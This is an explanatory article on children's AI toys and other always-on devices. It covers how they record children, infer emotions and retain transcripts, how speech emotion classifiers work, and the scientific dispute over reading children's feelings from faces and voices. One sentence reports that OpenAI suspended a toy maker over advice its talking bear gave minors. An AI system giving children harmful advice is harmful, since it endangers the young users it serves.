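# Emotion inference on children by always-on devices, and the use of their conversations to train AI

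## Devices that listen to children and where the recordings go

Many homes now contain toys, speakers, baby monitors and small robots with microphones and internet connections. When a child speaks near one, software on a distant server may turn the speech into text, compose an answer and keep a record of both. Some products also perform emotion inference, which means assigning the child an emotional state, such as "sad" or "excited", based on the voice, face, body signals or words. Developers can later use the records as training data, the examples from which they set an AI model's parameters.

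An always-on device has a microphone or camera that stays ready to capture, even if it sends data only after a trigger such as a spoken name. The term covers both a speaker that transmits nothing for most of the day and a baby monitor that streams all night. In the United States, the main law on how companies may use the data these devices capture is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which covers children under 13. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, with special provisions for children, and the AI Act adds rules for systems that infer emotions from bodily or behavioural data.

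Toys with a built-in chatbot are the newest of these products. In December 2025, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, polled 1,004 parents of children aged eight or under for *AI in the Toy Box* (2026). *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that 49% of these parents had bought such a toy or were considering one. Only 15% had bought one and another 10% definitely planned to, so about half of the 49% were less sure about buying.

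Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that 83% of parents polled were concerned about data collection and that 42% wanted AI toys to save nothing. Another 27% would accept storage if they could view and delete the data, and 19% only if the data stayed on the device. Common Sense Media argues that AI toys cannot function without extensive data collection. A toy that relies on a remote chatbot does have to transmit the child's words, but the company decides whether to keep them after the toy has answered.

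Ulanoff (2026) reported in early December that Amazon was pulling many AI toys from its store and placing strict controls on future AI gadgets for children.

### What the devices sense, and what their makers advertise

The simplest chatbot toy is a stuffed animal with a microphone and a speaker inside. Curio, a Silicon Valley company, sells eight plush characters of this kind, which need no screen and connect to the family's wifi through a "Voice Box". Curio's emotional claims are modest: the toy "adjusts its tone depending on the responses from a child", simplifying an answer when the child is stuck. The toy could do this from the child's words alone, without an emotion label. Bondu is a stuffed dinosaur that also works by voice. The list of personal information in its *Privacy Policy* (2025) includes voice data and conversations but not emotion. Common Sense Media, which tested Curio's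 Grem, Bondu and a robot called Miko 3, nevertheless lists analysis of emotional tone among the data that AI toys gather. This claim covers AI toys in general, so it is weaker evidence than a maker's own statement about a particular product.

Miko has marketed its home robot as able to recognize children's moods. Miko 3 is a small wheeled robot for children aged five to ten, with a wide-angle camera, two microphones and a distance sensor. Its product page describes it as "reacting to your actions and moods with fun facial expressions". An older Miko brochure lists "Emotion Detection" next to face recognition among the camera's functions. In the brochure, Miko claims that the robot "Identifies, Recollects, And Remembers The Child's Moods". Under Miko's *Privacy policy* (2026), users also agree that the company may collect their "face, voice and emotional states" to help them log in and to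 improve their experience.

Before Miko, Embodied sold a $1,500 robot called Moxie on these terms. Its *Privacy Policy* (2023) described Moxie as a support for the "emotional and social development" of children aged five to ten. GZERO Media reported in 2024 that Moxie recorded video and audio of the child and derived facial-expression data from them, and that OpenAI's technology analysed the conversations. Embodied said it did not store the recordings. A company can make that promise and still keep the expression data computed from a video, and the same gap exists in current products.

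Curio's *What is an AI Toy?* includes robotic pets as another type of AI toy. They respond to touch as well as sound, so a robot dog may wag its tail when a child strokes it and whimper when the child ignores it.

Smart speakers and baby monitors are older and more familiar. A speaker has microphones that listen for its wake word. A monitor has a microphone and usually a camera, and it transmits constantly because parents buy it for the live feed. Neither device needs emotion inference to work, but both collect the same kind of audio as a toy, and a company can add emotion software on its servers without changing anything in the child's room.

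Wearables can record motion or pulse as well as sound. Someone else's wearable may also pick up a child's voice. Meta's AI glasses, for instance, are not a children's product, but a parent may well wear them at home. Meta can keep voice recordings from the glasses for up to a year unless the user deletes them sooner, and its staff review some of them after altering the pitch. Meta also stores transcripts by default to help improve its products.

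### What switches the microphone on

How much a device records depends more on what starts and stops the recording than on the type of device. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested four AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, and found three different ways of starting and stopping recording.

With push-to-talk, the child holds down a button while she speaks. This gives the clearest boundary, since the microphone captures nothing unless somebody is pressing the button.

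A device with a wake word keeps its microphone on all the time, while a small program on the device checks the sound for one phrase. The device typically holds a short stretch of sound in a memory buffer, overwrites it continually, and sends nothing until it detects the phrase. The program is small enough for very cheap hardware. Home Assistant, an open-source home automation project, runs one on a low-power chip. Detection is never perfect. Picovoice's *Porcupine Wake Word*, a commercial detector, has a sensitivity setting between 0 and 1, and raising it reduces missed calls but increases false alarms. A false alarm in a bedroom sends a private conversation to a server. Common Sense Media's testers saw toys respond to non-speech sounds and to speech not directed at them.

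Even when a device activates correctly, it can record more than the request. Miko's robot continually listens for "Hey, Miko" and then keeps recording for ten seconds after the user stops talking. The company warns that the robot may pick up other people nearby. Miko's page for parents, *Safety, Privacy & Responsible AI*, accurately states that the microphone always works in "tap-to-activate" or "wake-word" mode, but it doesn't mention the extra ten seconds.

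Some toys listen continuously without a wake phrase. Curio's toys start listening when a child shakes them or presses the power button, and stop when someone says "shut off", holds the button down, or leaves the toy inactive for ten minutes. Murray and colleagues also came across a toy that listened continuously, and it surprised them by joining a nearby conversation.

### An invented example

This case is invented, but each part resembles something a maker or tester has described. A six-year-old girl is in bed with a soft toy that has been listening continuously since she picked it up. She tells it that her parents shout and that she is frightened. The toy answers kindly and offers a story. A minute later, the company's system holds four records of what she said.

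| Record | Contents | Who holds a copy in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Audio file | Eleven seconds of her voice, with adult voices faintly behind it | Toy maker, on a hosting firm's servers; transcription firm while it processes the file |
| Transcript | "Mummy and Daddy shout and I'm scared" | Toy maker and hosting firm; model supplier; parents' app |
| Emotion label | "sad, 0.71" | Toy maker and hosting firm |
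| "Memory" summary | "Parents argue at night. Child gets frightened. Likes a story to calm down." | Toy maker and hosting firm; model supplier whenever a new conversation begins |

The software gave "sad" a score of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in the transcript the girl said she was scared.

### From the microphone to the stored log

Curio's toys encrypt the audio and send it over wifi to the company's servers. Speech recognition then turns it into text, a step that often involves a second company. Curio's *Is My Child's AI Toy Safe From Hackers?* names two outside vendors: Kids Web Services, which provides parental-consent tools, and Azure Cognitive Services, Microsoft's package of speech and language software. Elsewhere Curio claims to develop all its cloud infrastructure in-house, which is hard to reconcile with its use of a Microsoft service. Bondu sends voice data to an outside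 speech-to-text provider. Miko's policy is inconsistent. In it, Miko denies sharing audio files with any third party, yet lists speech-to-text providers among the firms with which it may share any personal information it collects.

All three companies say they delete the audio once they have the text. If the maker in the invented example did the same, the audio file would not exist, but the other records would remain.

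The transcript goes next to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model does not store earlier conversations, so the toy maker's software typically assembles a prompt, a block of text containing instructions for talking to a young child, details about this child, notes from past conversations and the new sentence. Whoever runs the model, which may be an outside supplier, receives the whole prompt. The maker of a talking bear called Kumma was a customer of OpenAI, which had just suspended the company over the advice the toy gave to minors when OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reported on the bear. Curio also uses a third-party AI service, which it says holds data only for the length of one conversation. Bondu states that it processes transcripts entirely on its own cloud servers and does not share them with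 OpenAI. Miko promises that it does not retain prompts after processing, but its policy describes its suppliers only by category. In a February 2026 letter from Senator Blackburn's office (2026), Blackburn and Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Miko which AI models it used and which companies received its data.

A text-to-speech service turns the model's written answer into a voice. Bondu uses another outside firm for this. The reply can also reveal a child's private information, because a sympathetic reply usually repeats what the child has said. "I'm sorry your mummy and daddy were shouting" discloses nearly as much as the girl's own sentence. The senators' staff captured the network traffic of a Miko 3 and found what appeared to be all of the toy's audio replies open to public download. The replies covered thousands of conversations or more and went back to December 2025.

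The companies differ widely in how long they keep conversation logs. Curio deletes transcripts after 90 days. Bondu keeps them until 12 months after the customer closes the account. Miko keeps transcripts, which it describes as stripped of personal data, until it deletes the account, but its rule for idle accounts is ambiguous. An account becomes "inactive" after 24 months without use and is deleted 24 months after that, which would make four years in all. But the clause about warning parents implies deletion at the end of the first 24 months. Miko adds that copies may remain in backups for a further period, for example 90 days. Removing personal data from a transcript also takes more than removing names. The girl's sentence contains no name, but a neighbour or teacher who knew which house it came from could still identify her.

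Parents see part of this log through an app. Grem and Bondu provide written transcripts, while Miko 3 does not, according to Common Sense Media. Its testers also found that words were missing from parents' transcripts without explanation, so the parents' copy may not match the company's. Parental access is an important safeguard, and many parents want it. But in the invented example, it lets the girl's parents read what she said about them, and she has no way of knowing that they can.

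Published time limits mostly cover audio and transcripts, and much less often cover what software derives from them. Curio promotes its toys' ability to learn from conversations, but its 90-day limit applies to the transcripts. A memory note such as "parents argue at night" is a separate record, and deleting the sentence it came from does not delete the note. The same is true of emotion labels. Miko's retention schedule has rows for audio, transcripts, prompts and customer-support emails, but none for emotional states. The policy mentions them only in its paragraph on biometric data, which Miko may keep for up to three years after the last use. The senators asked Miko what data the phrase "emotional states" referred to and how the company was using it.

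## How software infers an emotion from a voice, a face or words

The label "sad, 0.71" in the invented example could have come from the girl's voice, her words or, if the toy had a camera, her face. Developers usually build all three kinds of software the same way. They collect recordings or texts that already have emotion labels, adjust a model until its outputs match those labels, and then apply the model to new people. The software can only choose from the emotions on the developers' list, and what it learns depends on who supplied the labels.

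### Categories and dimensions

Most products use categories, meaning that the software picks one emotion from a fixed list. The list often goes back to the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that people everywhere share a few basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Developers normally add "neutral" and then shorten or extend the list. MSP-Podcast, a large collection of English podcast clips that many researchers use, has eight named categories and an "other". *ChildVox* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) brings together 17 datasets of mostly children's sounds, and the one for emotion in speech has only four labels: anger, happy, neutral and sad. A model trained on those four cannot output "afraid", which alone could explain why a girl who said she was scared got the label "sad".

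The alternative is to place each emotion on a few continuous scales, or dimensions. According to *iMiGUE-Speech* (2026), which applies this scheme to athletes' post-match interviews, arousal runs from calm to excited, valence from negative to positive, and dominance from submissive to confident. Fear and sadness both have negative valence, but a frightened child is usually more agitated than a sad one, so arousal separates them. Fear and excitement both have high arousal, so software must use valence to tell them apart.

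Researchers can collect both kinds of label for the same clip. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) describes how people labelling clips for MSP-Podcast choose a category and also rate each dimension from 1 to 7. Dimensions suit mild or mixed states better, but few parents could use an app that reported "valence 2.5". A company that wants to show parents a word has to decide where on the scale "sad" begins, and parents would not see that decision.

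### From a voice to "sad, 0.71"

A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second. Speech models commonly take 16,000 measurements per second, so the girl's eleven-second recording is a list of 176,000 numbers, called a waveform. Earlier emotion software reduced this list to features that engineers chose by hand. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) gives speech rate, pitch and intensity as typical examples, and describes eGeMAPS, a compact standard set of 88 features. Other systems compute a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time, which a neural network can process much like an image.

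Many recent systems start instead from a self-supervised speech encoder, a large network that has learned from speech without any emotion labels. *SISER* (2026) builds on the well-known encoder wav2vec 2.0. In training, wav2vec 2.0 receives recordings with stretches masked and has to pick the correct content for each gap from among wrong alternatives. To do this well, it has to learn a great deal about how speech sounds. The trained encoder turns a waveform into about 50 frames per second, each a list of several hundred or more numbers that describes a brief slice of sound in its context.

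These frames also carry information about who is speaking. To reduce this information, *SISER* trains a second classifier to identify the speaker, then adjusts the encoder to make that classifier fail. Without such a step, a model may partly learn how particular people sound when angry.

The girl's recording produces about 550 frames but needs only one label. Because people normally label a whole utterance, developers average the frames into a single list of numbers, as *TTS-CtrlNet* (2025) explains. This step, called pooling, discards the order of events, so a voice that starts steadily and ends in tears gets one average. If parents are shouting in the background, their voices are included in the average unless the software removes them first.

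A small classifier then converts the pooled numbers into one raw score, or logit, for each emotion on the list. The softmax function turns the logits into positive shares that add up to 1. If zₖ is the logit for emotion k, its share is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over all the emotions on the list. Suppose that the logits for the girl's recording are 2.4 for sad, 1.0 for neutral, 0.2 for angry and −0.5 for happy. The softmax shares are then 0.71, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.04, and the toy's software stores only the largest.

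The classifier learns its scores from labelled clips. For each clip, the training software compares the shares with the label, usually by means of the cross-entropy loss:

L = −ln pₜ

Here pₜ is the share the model gave to the labelled emotion. If the label is "sad", a share of 0.71 gives a loss of about 0.34. If the label is "angry", the share of 0.08 gives a loss of about 2.5. The software repeatedly averages the loss over many clips and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower it.

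The 0.71 is therefore the share that "sad" received among the four labels. It does not measure how sad the girl was, and a miserable child and a slightly tired one could both get 0.71. It means a 71% chance of being right only if the model is calibrated, so that about 71% of the clips scoring 0.71 have the matching label. Developers can check this, but good calibration on adult podcast speakers is weak evidence of good calibration on a six-year-old talking in bed. Even a perfectly calibrated model would only predict the label that an annotator would have chosen.

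The number for each emotion also depends on which other emotions are on the list. If the developers had included "afraid" and the recording had a logit of 3.0 for it, with the other logits unchanged, "afraid" would get 0.56 and "sad" would drop to 0.31.

Models that predict dimensions output one number per scale, without a softmax. *EmoTale* (Hjuler, Skat-Rørdam and colleagues, 2025) compared one such model with human ratings of emotional speech in several languages. The model agreed well with people on arousal but less well on valence in every dataset. If this carries over to children, a toy could be fairly good at detecting that a child is worked up but worse at telling whether she is delighted or terrified.

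### Faces

Miko's "Emotion Detection" uses the robot's camera, so it presumably relies on the face. Such software typically finds the face in an image, crops and straightens it, and passes it to a neural network that produces a list of numbers. A classifier and a softmax then process these numbers as they do for a voice. Some systems first estimate which facial muscles have moved, such as those that raise the corners of the mouth, and then assign an emotion. With video, the software can average over several images. The face has to be visible and reasonably well lit, so this method is unsuitable for a soft toy under a blanket.

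### Words

A toy that runs on a language model can respond to a child's feelings without an emotion classifier. If a child says "Mummy and Daddy shout and I'm scared", those words become part of the model's prompt. The model has learned from a large amount of human writing how people answer frightened children, so it produces a comforting reply.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic studied a model's internal activity between reading a message and replying. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions, which left a distinct pattern for each one. These patterns also appeared in response to messages that never named an emotion.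 In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol. When the researchers changed only the dose, from safe to dangerous, the pattern for "terrified" became stronger.

When the researchers artificially strengthened one of these patterns, the model's text and stated preferences shifted to match it. In conversations where the user's emotion differed from the one expected in the reply, the "loving" pattern rose just before the model began to answer, whether the user was nervous, angry or bored. The 171 patterns differed mainly along two dimensions, roughly valence and arousal, which psychologists also use to describe emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this means that the model feels anything. A model in a toy can represent a child's likely emotion and shape its answer accordingly, even if the company's database contains no emotion label.

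This information can also last beyond the sentence it came from. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, attached small classifiers to the inner layers of several openly available language models. The classifiers could still detect a text's initial emotional tone hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) later.

A company that wants an emotion label can ask a language model for one. Zhang and Zhong told the models to label each text with one of six emotions or "neutral", in a fixed format. The best of them, Qwen3-8B, matched the reference label 79% of the time. A larger model from the same family had produced the reference labels, so the figure measures agreement between two models, not how often either was right about the writer's emotion. With a stored transcript and one instruction, a company can create an emotion label months after the conversation, so deleting the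 label while keeping the transcript gives a child little protection.

### Models that combine sound and words

A transcript leaves out tone, so "I'm fine" looks the same whether a child says it cheerfully or through tears. Whether tone reaches the language model depends on how the toy maker connects the parts. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, describes a chain of speech recognition, a text model and a synthetic voice, which is also how Curio's and Bondu's toys work. A chain loses the tone when it converts the audio to text, unless the maker also runs a voice classifier. OpenAI also offers a single model that interprets the audio and answers in speech.

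Models of this second type that accept sound as well as text are called audio-language models. Peng and Nuchged (2026) explain in *Represented but Ignored* that a speech encoder first turns the recording into frames. A projector then converts the frames into the form that the text model uses for words. The text model processes the converted sound together with the written prompt, so cues from both the voice and the words can influence its reply. No step has to produce an emotion label.

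Companies already sell this ability. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) presents GPT-Realtime-2 as better able to speak "empathetically when a user is frustrated". Google's *Live API capabilities guide* describes a setting called "affective dialog" that makes the Gemini model adapt its response style to the user's expression and tone. According to Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities*, developers need this setting only for an older Gemini 2.5 model, and the instructions do not apply to Gemini 3.8 Live. The page does not specify whether the newer model adapts to tone by default.

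In Google's service, a transcript of the user's speech is also optional. A toy maker could therefore build a product that responds gently to a trembling voice and keeps neither a transcript nor a label. The EU AI Act also distinguishes between inferring emotion from a voice and inferring it from words alone, as a later section explains.

It is less clear how much these models use tone. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave models recordings in which the words were neutral and only the voice expressed an emotion. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the right emotion for 34.9% of the clips from the audio alone, compared with 16.9% for always guessing the most common emotion. On sarcastic clips, where voice and words conflict, it scored 36.9%, slightly below the 39.0% for always guessing the most common emotion.

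Peng and Nuchged offer a partial explanation. In three of the four open models they tested, information about emotion passed from the encoder into the text model. In most of their tests, they could still detect it deep inside the text model, but the models' answers often reflected only part of it.

The more recent *VocalGrad* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2026) tested whether people and models could tell if one property of a speech clip, such as pitch or volume, had been altered to rise or fall. People were right 94.4% of the time. The best of five models, which included Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 51.8%, barely better than guessing. A model might still react to an upset voice without being able to describe what changed in it, which is what this test measured. None of the three studies tested GPT-Realtime-2 or Gemini 3.8 Live, so they do not settle how well current voice products pick up tone. They do suggest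 that when an audio-language model seems sensitive to a speaker's feelings, much of that sensitivity may come from the words.

### Where the labels come from

The ground truth is the label treated as correct in training or testing. For emotions, this label nearly always records someone's judgement of the emotion or an instruction to express it.

The simplest source of labelled recordings is actors. RAVDESS, which *Geometric Second-Order Feature Correlation Learning for Self-Supervised Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) uses as a test, contains recordings of 24 professional actors performing eight emotions, with each recording labelled with the emotion the actor was asked to perform. Hjuler and colleagues recruited 18 people with acting experience, aged 9 to 39, who each spoke five bland sentences, such as "The tablecloth is lying on the fridge," in five emotions while recalling a time when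 they had felt that way. Acted speech gives clean labels and equal numbers of each emotion, but people act emotions more clearly than they usually show them. Even so, listeners identified the acted emotion 67.3% of the time in an older Danish collection that Hjuler and colleagues used for comparison.

Outside annotators can label natural speech, but they only report how a stranger sounds to them. At least five people rate each MSP-Podcast clip. The majority decides the category, and the ratings for each dimension are averaged, as *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) describes. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (2025) reports on a competition that used these clips but left those without a majority out of its test set. This removes the hardest cases, which a toy in a child's bedroom would still encounter.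 Feng and colleagues raise a related problem for children. Annotators often disagree about the causes of babies' cries and about emotional sounds, which may limit the scores that any model can reach.

Parents have an advantage over strangers because they know the child and often know what has just happened, but they may also read their own expectations into a sound. The child can report her own feelings, but a toddler has few words for them, and an older child may give the answer she thinks an adult wants. The next section covers whether labels from any of these people match what a child feels.

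AI models now supply labels as well. In *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026), the researchers generated happy, sad and angry speech with Google's models and kept a set of sentences only if an existing emotion classifier assigned the intended emotion to all of them. This produces tidy data at low cost, but the classifier's consistent mistakes pass into the new dataset.

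### How researchers score the result

Accuracy is the share of clips that a system labels correctly. It can be misleading when one emotion is much more common than the others, as "neutral" is in most everyday speech. Suppose a test has 100 clips, 90 neutral and 10 sad. A system that labels every clip "neutral" is 90% accurate but misses all 10 sad clips.

Unweighted average recall corrects for this by averaging the recall for each label, which is the share of clips with that label that the system labels correctly. The system above has a recall of 100% for neutral and 0% for sad, so its average is 50%, the same as for random guessing between two labels.

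Macro-F1 also takes false alarms into account. It uses precision, the share of the system's answers for a given emotion that are correct. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The system's precision for neutral is 0.90 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of about 0.95. Its F1 for sad is 0 because it finds no sad clips. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.47.

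Now suppose a second system finds six of the ten sad clips but also labels 12 neutral clips as sad.

| Measure | Always answers "neutral" | Finds 6 of 10 sad clips, with 12 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 84% |
| Unweighted average recall | 50% | 73% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

The second system is less accurate, but it is the only one that detects any sadness. It would still be a poor basis for alerts to parents, because 12 of its 18 "sad" labels are wrong.

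Chen and colleagues use another check, which estimates how accurate a system would be if it gave its usual mix of answers at random. For each emotion, they multiply the share of the system's answers that name it by the share of clips labelled with it, then add up the results. For the system that always answers "neutral", this gives 1 × 0.9 = 90%, which is its whole score. For the second system it gives about 76%, so only the remaining eight points of its 84% come from using the recordings.

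Hjuler and colleagues tested models on five emotions, so guessing would give an unweighted average recall of 20%. They trained each classifier on all the speakers but one and tested it on the person left out, so a classifier could not score well just because it had been trained on the same voice. Classifiers using the 88 hand-chosen eGeMAPS features reached 46.0%. Those using the basic wav2vec 2.0 encoder, a general-purpose speech model, reached only 29.7%, but those using a version that other researchers had trained further on people's emotion ratings of speech in MSP-Podcast reached 64.1%.

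## Whether children's faces and voices reveal what they feel

Scores such as macro-F1 measure how well a system reproduces the labels in its test data, not whether those labels match what the people in the recordings felt.

Psychologists have often confused these two questions, as Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It*. Many experiments on "emotion recognition" showed people photographs of faces and counted the correct answers. Most of the photographs showed people posing, so there was no feeling to identify, and the experiments measured how far observers agree about what a face looks like. Four sources of face images, mostly posed, were used in two-thirds of the face-perception studies in psychology and neuroscience between 2000 and 2020.

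### How often faces match feelings

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence for what it calls the common view, that each of Ekman's six basic emotions has a characteristic face, such as a scowl for anger. Software that labels a scowl "angry" infers the feeling from the face, and Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for making that inference.

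| Condition | What it requires of a scowl | State of the evidence in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Angry people usually scowl | Weak for adults' spontaneous expressions; no support for infants and toddlers |
| Specificity | People rarely scowl when they are not angry | Mostly unknown for adults, because few studies report how often the face appears without the emotion |
| Generalisability | The pattern holds across cultures, ages and settings | No studies of spontaneous faces in small, remote societies |
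| Validity | Independent evidence confirms that the person is angry | Almost no studies address it |

Barrett and colleagues called reliability strong if the expected face appeared in 70% to 90% of cases, moderate from 40% to 69%, and weak from 20% to 39%. In the largest analysis they cite, which pooled 76 studies of 4,487 people, the expected face appeared in an average of 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Barrett put the figure for anger at about 25% in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019). Angry people who did not scowl moved their faces in other ways.

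Reliability alone does not tell a parent what a scowl means. Suppose a child is angry for 10% of the time she spends with a robot and scowls in 25% of those moments. Suppose she also scowls in 10% of all other moments, perhaps because she is concentrating. The probability that a given scowl indicates anger is then

P(angry | scowl) = (0.25 × 0.10) / (0.25 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.22

If she scowled in only 1% of the other moments, the probability would be 0.74. The probability depends heavily on how often she scowls when she isn't angry, which researchers have seldom reported.

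People come much closer to the textbook faces when researchers ask them to pose an emotion. Barrett and colleagues conclude that these faces are stereotypes, or shared beliefs about expression that people do not follow very closely. Training software on actors may therefore teach it the stereotype. Even actors vary when they portray a detailed situation. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), researchers coded photographs of actors responding to scenarios. Of 13 emotions, only fear, happiness and surprise came with moderately reliable and specific faces.

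Wearable sensors don't solve this problem. Barrett and colleagues report that skin conductance, which changes with sweating, can rise, fall or stay the same when someone is angry, and can also rise during other emotions. They found no bodily or brain measurement that consistently identifies one emotion. EU legislators cited scientific doubts about emotion inference when they wrote the AI Act.

### The case for reading emotion from expressions

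Basic emotion theory, which grew out of Ekman's work, holds that certain emotions evolved with their own signals, but its current defenders do not claim that every angry person scowls. In *Debate*, an exchange with two critics, Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression and argue that people signal emotion through a changing combination of face, gaze, voice, head movement, posture and touch. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Tracy and other commentators on the Barrett review took a similar position and proposed measuring all these signals together. If they are right, the common view is easier to refute than theirs, and researchers who study only faces will underestimate how much people reveal, but a soft toy with only a microphone would also miss most of the signal.

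The two sides also disagree about how to interpret the pooled results. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined studies of whether six emotions occur together with their expected facial expressions. Studies that measured the complete expression showed an average effect of only .13. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same analyses, calculating that the association was as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. They also objected to the exclusion of some studies, such as those that compared the same person in different emotional states, and argued that including them would have shown a stronger link.

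Much of this disagreement is about the standard of proof. The analysis of 76 studies in the Barrett review found an average correlation of .31 between an emotion and its expected face. Social psychologists would consider that a fairly large effect. The square of .31 is about .10, so the emotion accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the expression. A link of this size is real and worth studying, but it is a poor basis for telling a parent what their child felt on a particular evening.

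Cowen, Keltner and colleagues have tried to improve on small laboratory studies by collecting far more data. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (abstract reproduced on Bownds's blog, 2020), they applied machine learning to recordings of real-world behaviour and concluded that people in different parts of the world make similar faces in similar situations. This is evidence against the idea that expressions are arbitrary local customs, but a situation is only an indirect guide to what a person in it feels.

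A later study by the same researchers, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, together with the feelings these people reported. Facial expressions predicted at least 12 dimensions of reported feeling. This is probably the best evidence that defenders of emotion inference have, because it compares expressions with what people said they felt rather than with a stranger's guess. The study also found very large differences between individuals, so a pattern that holds across thousands of people may fit a particular person badly.

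In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate natural facial expressions and rate their meaning. A neural network found 28 dimensions of meaning in the ratings, far more than a six-emotion model would suggest. The ratings record what people see in a face, so they do not test whether observers judge feelings correctly. Several researchers on both studies work at Hume AI, which develops emotion-measuring software and has a commercial interest in the results. Neither study focused on children.

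### Infants and young children

If each emotion had an inborn facial expression, it should be easiest to see in infants, who cannot yet hide their feelings to be polite. Camras and Shutter (2010) reviewed the research in *Emotional Facial Expressions in Infancy* and concluded that the evidence did not support a fixed set of facial expressions for separate emotions.

Two experiments in the Barrett review show why. Camras and colleagues showed 11-month-olds in the United States, China and Japan a growling toy gorilla head to frighten them, and held their arms still to anger them. Observers judged the babies fearful or angry from their body movements, but the babies made the same facial movements in both situations. In the other experiment, researchers restrained infants' arms and recorded the expected anger face only 24% of the time. The surprise face appeared in 54% of the infants. When a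 masked stranger approached, 13% showed the fear face and 37% the joy face.

Some infant expressions may have no emotional meaning. Newborns raise their eyebrows when they open their mouths, which produces a "surprised" face even when nothing surprising has happened. Infants also draw their brows into the "sad" position when they try to lift their heads.

Negative expressions are especially hard to tell apart. From four months on, infants often mix signs of sadness and anger in a single expression. Many researchers take this as evidence that young babies feel only general distress. *A framework for infants' emerging affect-cognition interface* (2026) proposes instead that the two emotions are separate but tend to become active together. In one experiment it draws on, researchers repeatedly broke the link between what infants did and what happened next, and infants showed fewer blended expressions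 the second time. On this account, a baby could be both sad and angry, and experience would help to separate the two emotions. Under either explanation, a baby's face would not give a monitor enough evidence to report "angry" instead of "sad".

Older children's faces are not easy to read either. Barrett and colleagues describe a study in which trained videographers recorded families at home for four days. In situations that the researchers classed as making children angry, such as arguments with siblings or refusals by parents, children raised their voices 42% of the time, whined about 21% of the time and scowled only 16.2% of the time. The researchers suggested that whining is more likely to get a parent's attention than scowling, which is easy to ignore.

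This does not necessarily favour microphones over cameras, because children also raise their voices in play, and high arousal alone does not distinguish anger from excitement. The home study only counted how often children raised their voices in several kinds of situation. It did not show that a listener could infer the feeling from the voice.

Both percentages may also be low because some of the children were not angry. The researchers decided which situations should make a child angry, but a child who does her homework without scowling may not mind it. The same doubt applies to the infants whose arms the researchers held still. These studies are therefore better evidence against labeling children's emotions with confidence than evidence that anger does not show.

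By about the age of three, North American children have begun to understand that a face can hide a feeling. In one experiment, the psychologist Pamela Cole promised preschool children a reward for completing a task, then gave them a beautifully wrapped but disappointing present, such as broken sunglasses. When an unfamiliar adult smiled at them, the children smiled and thanked her. Many also looked down, slumped their shoulders and made negative remarks about the present. A classifier that used only the mouth and cheeks would probably label them "happy". Visually impaired children behaved the same way, so children can learn to smile politely without seeing other people do it. These experiments did not test whether children would also smile politely at a talking robot.

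Children also sometimes make the prototypical expression of an emotion when they are unlikely to be feeling it. *Spontaneously Produced Facial Expressions in Infants and Children* reports this finding from studies in which Camras and colleagues observed one infant during daily care, gave other infants frightening and frustrating experiences, recorded mothers and children discussing a disagreement, and analysed children's reactions to an internet prank.

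### How context, culture and disability change the reading

Adults rarely judge a face on its own. They interpret an infant's narrowed eyes as distress if the infant is crying and as greater pleasure if the infant is smiling. In the study of professional actors, observers rated the same photographs differently when they also read the scenario the actor was portraying. A parent who hears a scream from the next room usually knows whether the child was playing a moment earlier, while a toy's classifier may have only a few seconds of sound.

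Culture affects both the faces people make and how others interpret them. The Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea consistently read a wide-eyed, gasping face as a sign that someone intends to attack, while many Western researchers treat it as fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence of universal emotion perception in two studies of the Hadza people of Tanzania. According to *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* (2026), people in East Asian cultures often recognise the standard faces for fear, surprise, anger and disgust significantly less well than people in Western cultures. These results mostly concern how adults judge faces, and much less is known about how children's spontaneous expressions differ between cultures. They still matter for a toy, because its training labels come from adults of a particular culture.

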